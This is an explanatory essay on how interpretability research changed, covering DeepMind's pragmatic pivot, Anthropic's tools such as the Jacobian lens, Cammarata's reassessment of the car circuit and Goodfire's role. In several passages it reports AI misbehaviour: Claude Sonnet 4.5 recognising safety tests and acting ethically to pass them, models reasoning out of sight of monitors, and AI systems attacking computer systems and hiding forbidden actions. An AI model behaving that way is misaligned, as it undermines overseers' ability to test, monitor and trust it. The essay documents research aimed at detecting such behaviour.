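Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a forum post signed by eight people. They now wanted to work on whatever would most help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people), and to choose problems that suited their skills. They said this was no longer really mechanistic interpretability and they did not care much about the name.

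The team's main evidence against the old approach was its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. It had judged each new version by how accurately it rebuilt a layer's outputs and how few entries it needed at once. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much the improvements mattered. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was very unlikely, and the team could not tell how much error was acceptable.

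Nanda and colleagues learned more from testing predictions. If an autoencoder's features matched the model's own concepts, a detector built from a few of them should have worked better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it generally did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge. The team concluded that it had made "significant tactical errors" and should have used proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success would be real evidence of progress towards the larger goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the next day, Nanda presented the change as a way to work on safety problems in today's models.

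The post's leading example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to this awareness, and subtracted it as the model ran:

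new internal state = old internal state − strength × direction for "this is a test"

The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time, a result that didn't require understanding its circuits. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so 8 per cent may not be the true rate either, but it was much more informative than zero.

Some readers objected to the new approach. One argued that asking what research will achieve within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theories they had yet to invent. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The year spent on autoencoders supports the reply, but the work on curve detectors supports the objection, since no practical task would have led anyone to spend months on it.

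### Anthropic and its misbehaving models

Lindsey's reasons for Anthropic's change had more to do with how the newest models behaved. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, people who check a model by reading its reasoning will miss more and more. Lindsey's team therefore wanted tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

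Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team had already put a lot of work into finding out what a model had been "thinking" at such moments. It also kept some basic research, including work on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations.

One example of the tools involved is the Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts a model is using partway through its calculation. It measures how strongly a small change in a middle layer would affect what comes later, then averages the result over many positions in many texts. Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the method in a recent project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which researchers work with mentors from the company. Anthropic described the problem with the earlier method as noise from some of the positions.

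Suppose three positions give estimates of 2.0, 2.2 and −6.0 for the same connection. The average is −0.6, which has the wrong sign if the third estimate is noise. The new version sorts positions into clusters and learns which clusters to discard, which would leave an average of 2.1 here. It found the unwritten steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. However, the circuits program aimed to explain how the weights produce a concept, and a lens of this kind shows only which concept is present.

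### Would another funder have decided differently?

Google DeepMind's team gave reasons for giving up its disappointing autoencoders that would have applied anywhere, including at a university. A grant-maker might have stopped paying sooner. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants lasted at most two years. DARPA's program lasted four, but it required teams to show from the start that their explanations helped users, which is close to what Nanda's team now calls a proxy task. Anthropic's team pursued full understanding for about four years before its priorities shifted.

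A tenured professor could have ignored all this and continued the research. But the companies did not all make the same choice. In November 2025, a few weeks before the DeepMind announcement, OpenAI's researchers published ambitious work on circuits in sparse models. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out success for more ambitious goals and were not asking others to stop.

The employer probably made more difference at Anthropic, which had to explain why its own product broke into somebody's computer. A university would have been under less pressure to move researchers from long-term work to such investigations. It is less clear whether the move harmed the research, because Anthropic's founders had backed interpretability in the hope that it would catch dangerous behaviour, and the company now had some to study. But the long-term work did lose some of the few people who could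 do it on Anthropic's models, and outsiders cannot replace them unless the company gives them access.

### Was the car circuit a mistake?

The objection that Cammarata published in October 2026 is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a network has three neurons, each of which responds to one kind of dog, and it also stores the car feature by making all three respond to cars. A later neuron could recover the car like this:

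car signal = max(0, n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2)

A car makes all three neurons output 1, so the signal is 3 − 2 = 1. One kind of dog makes only one neuron respond, and 1 − 2 is below zero, so the signal is 0. The network has stored four features in three neurons and can still tell a car from a dog. But the arrangement is only useful if a later neuron adds up the outputs this way.

Cammarata found no such neuron in InceptionV1. He now thinks the car feature was an ordinary input to the dog neurons, because a network often builds a broader detector out of several narrower ones. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he also now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share. This is plausible for the faces, but it is harder to see how a V would explain the cat legs that *Zoom In* also reported.

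Cammarata proposes that most language model neurons with several meanings got them by extending from one meaning to a related one, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Cammarata says the pattern first appeared in a forgotten part of the 2021 study of CLIP.

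The difference affects which method researchers should use. If a network puts features together only because they rarely interfere, researchers learn almost nothing from the grouping and must first separate the features, which sparse autoencoders were meant to do. If the meanings grew out of one another, researchers can study the neurons directly, as the Clarity team did. OpenAI had taken the opposite view when it announced the sparse models, because most neurons in ordinary networks seemed to do many different jobs.

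Some of the work on autoencoders may therefore have been unnecessary. The car circuit was only part of the reason for that work, because researchers at several companies had also looked at neurons in language models and found them baffling.

### The figures then and now

| Study | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), as cited by Cammarata | A small language model with one layer | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
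| OpenAI's automated project (2023), as cited by Cammarata | A language model | About 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable |
| Cammarata (2026), preliminary | Qwen3-32B | About 90 per cent had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood |
| Tigges and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Most neurons had only one computational role, or one that mattered far more than the rest |

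The table makes progress look greater than it was, because the studies used different models and different rules. Cammarata, for instance, gives more weight to strong responses than to weak ones, and warns that his percentages change with the threshold.

Better tools account for part of the difference. One neuron Cammarata studied responds to the Titanic and also appeared to respond to some unrelated things. In many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the earlier tool missed because it covered only the preceding words. This explains one neuron well, but a researcher determined to find a connection between two meanings usually can, so Cammarata's judgements needed a harder test.

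In one test, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron outputs to zero in the model's expert layers, which are divided into groups of neurons, only a few of which are used at a time. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had started at 2.0, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability given to the correct token would have fallen from 13.5 per cent (e^−2.0) to 12.8 per cent (e^−2.058). Most of what neurons do therefore seems to depend on their rare strong responses, much as the Clarity team had argued for curve detectors.

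AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds, and it can still leave most positive predictions wrong. If a neuron responded to 1 passage in 100, and the predictor was wrong equally often in both directions, then out of 10,000 passages it would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick 495 others. Only about one in six of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

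In another test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model worse, and then replaced its outputs with ones a simulator had worked out from the neuron's description alone. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The test covered only strong responses, but it showed that the descriptions contained information the network uses.

The agents could also write texts that made neurons respond more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Anthropic's team lost feature visualization when it moved to language models in 2021, and these texts are a rough replacement. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

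The forum user testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts had produced these results. People want interpretability for situations nobody has seen before, so the user proposed tests on nonsense, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on malicious instructions. An explanation would have to predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt. This demand is reasonable and close to the one Nanda's team had made of its own work.

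More established researchers were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the 2020 study of BERT, thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the larger picture. Cammarata himself said some readers had taken his claims too far and it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

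Hilton and Cammarata may both be right. Someone could describe every neuron in a circuit well without understanding the circuit, because that also requires knowing how the neurons work together.

### Why did the correction take six years?

Cammarata publicly withdrew his reading of the car circuit more than six years after *Zoom In* was published in March 2020. The article appeared in a journal that Olah co-founded, in a series whose authors decided what to include. A sceptical reviewer might have asked for a second example, or for the later neuron that was supposed to recover the car. But reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, and Olah and colleagues had already described their claims as speculative.

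Almost nobody had both the skill to check the circuit and a reason to do so, even though anyone could download InceptionV1 and OpenAI had put its neurons on a public website. After the Circuits thread ended, the field moved on to language models. A university laboratory that kept working on InceptionV1 might have revisited the circuit sooner, though universities also give researchers little reward for rechecking old results.

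One commenter on the DeepMind post, a longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, instead blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah and thought the community should examine it. The commenter said Olah's approach had been "so dominant for years". The car circuit fits this complaint quite well, since it was a single published case with so much influence.

There is also good evidence that researchers could correct one another quickly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of forum posts, Bushnaq (2024) warned that sparse autoencoders were much less accurate than published scores suggested. He estimated that replacing one layer's outputs with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

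Most papers hid this by reporting loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take far more computing power than the early ones. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda, who worked on autoencoders at competing companies, both largely agreed with him. (The same warning applies to the 2.9 per cent rise in the Goodfire study, which could represent a good deal of lost training.)

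Other people continued to treat neurons as worth interpreting, and Tigges and colleagues cite studies from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025 that did so. The field had also grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda. The slow correction is therefore stronger evidence about one abandoned line of work on image networks than about interpretability as a whole.

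### What can outsiders still check?

Companies can shape a field without giving orders, because researchers tend to go where the best models and colleagues are. For each of the circuits program's sixteen publications, the main employer was a company. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a survey that Sharkey and colleagues published in a journal in September 2025, had a more mixed byline. Of the first 21 people listed, five worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the others belonged to universities, nonprofits and smaller companies. The byline shows that many people outside the large companies were able to evaluate the field's research, though it doesn't show who chose the field's questions.

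Defenders of the company teams usually say that the teams published openly, and the record supports this. The Clarity team gave away its notebooks and software, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for their improved lens and a demonstration on a public Qwen model. Anthropic also shares unfinished results, which it asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A traditional journal would not have printed most of these unfinished results, and other researchers would have had to wait for them or do without.

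Published methods are not enough to check a result if the model is private. Cammarata could recheck a claim from his time at OpenAI while working for another company, because the claim was about a network that anyone could download and retrain. If Anthropic's investigators misread what Claude Mythos 5.2 was thinking during an incident, a former employee could not find the mistake in 2032. As the company teams turn from public networks to investigating their own products, they will produce more results that outsiders cannot check. Nobody outside the large companies can say whether Goodfire's findings hold for those companies' private models, either.

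### Goodfire and its independence

A company, Goodfire, also paid for Cammarata's correction. Goodfire sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, so a finding that networks are easier to understand than people feared is good for its business. That interest makes independent checks more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the work, which includes tests that could have failed.

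The market for this expertise has changed greatly since the Clarity team's time. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 2,400 times the estimated $2.1 million a year for the Clarity team. The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times and that the talks also covered a possible partnership.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards from within. Goodfire can publish what it finds, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire thus has Anthropic as a backer, and OpenAI is both the company it will assess and a possible buyer. It is unclear whether the talks had ended when OpenAI made the announcement. Goodfire will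 need to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods, both of which are in OpenAI's rules for assessors.
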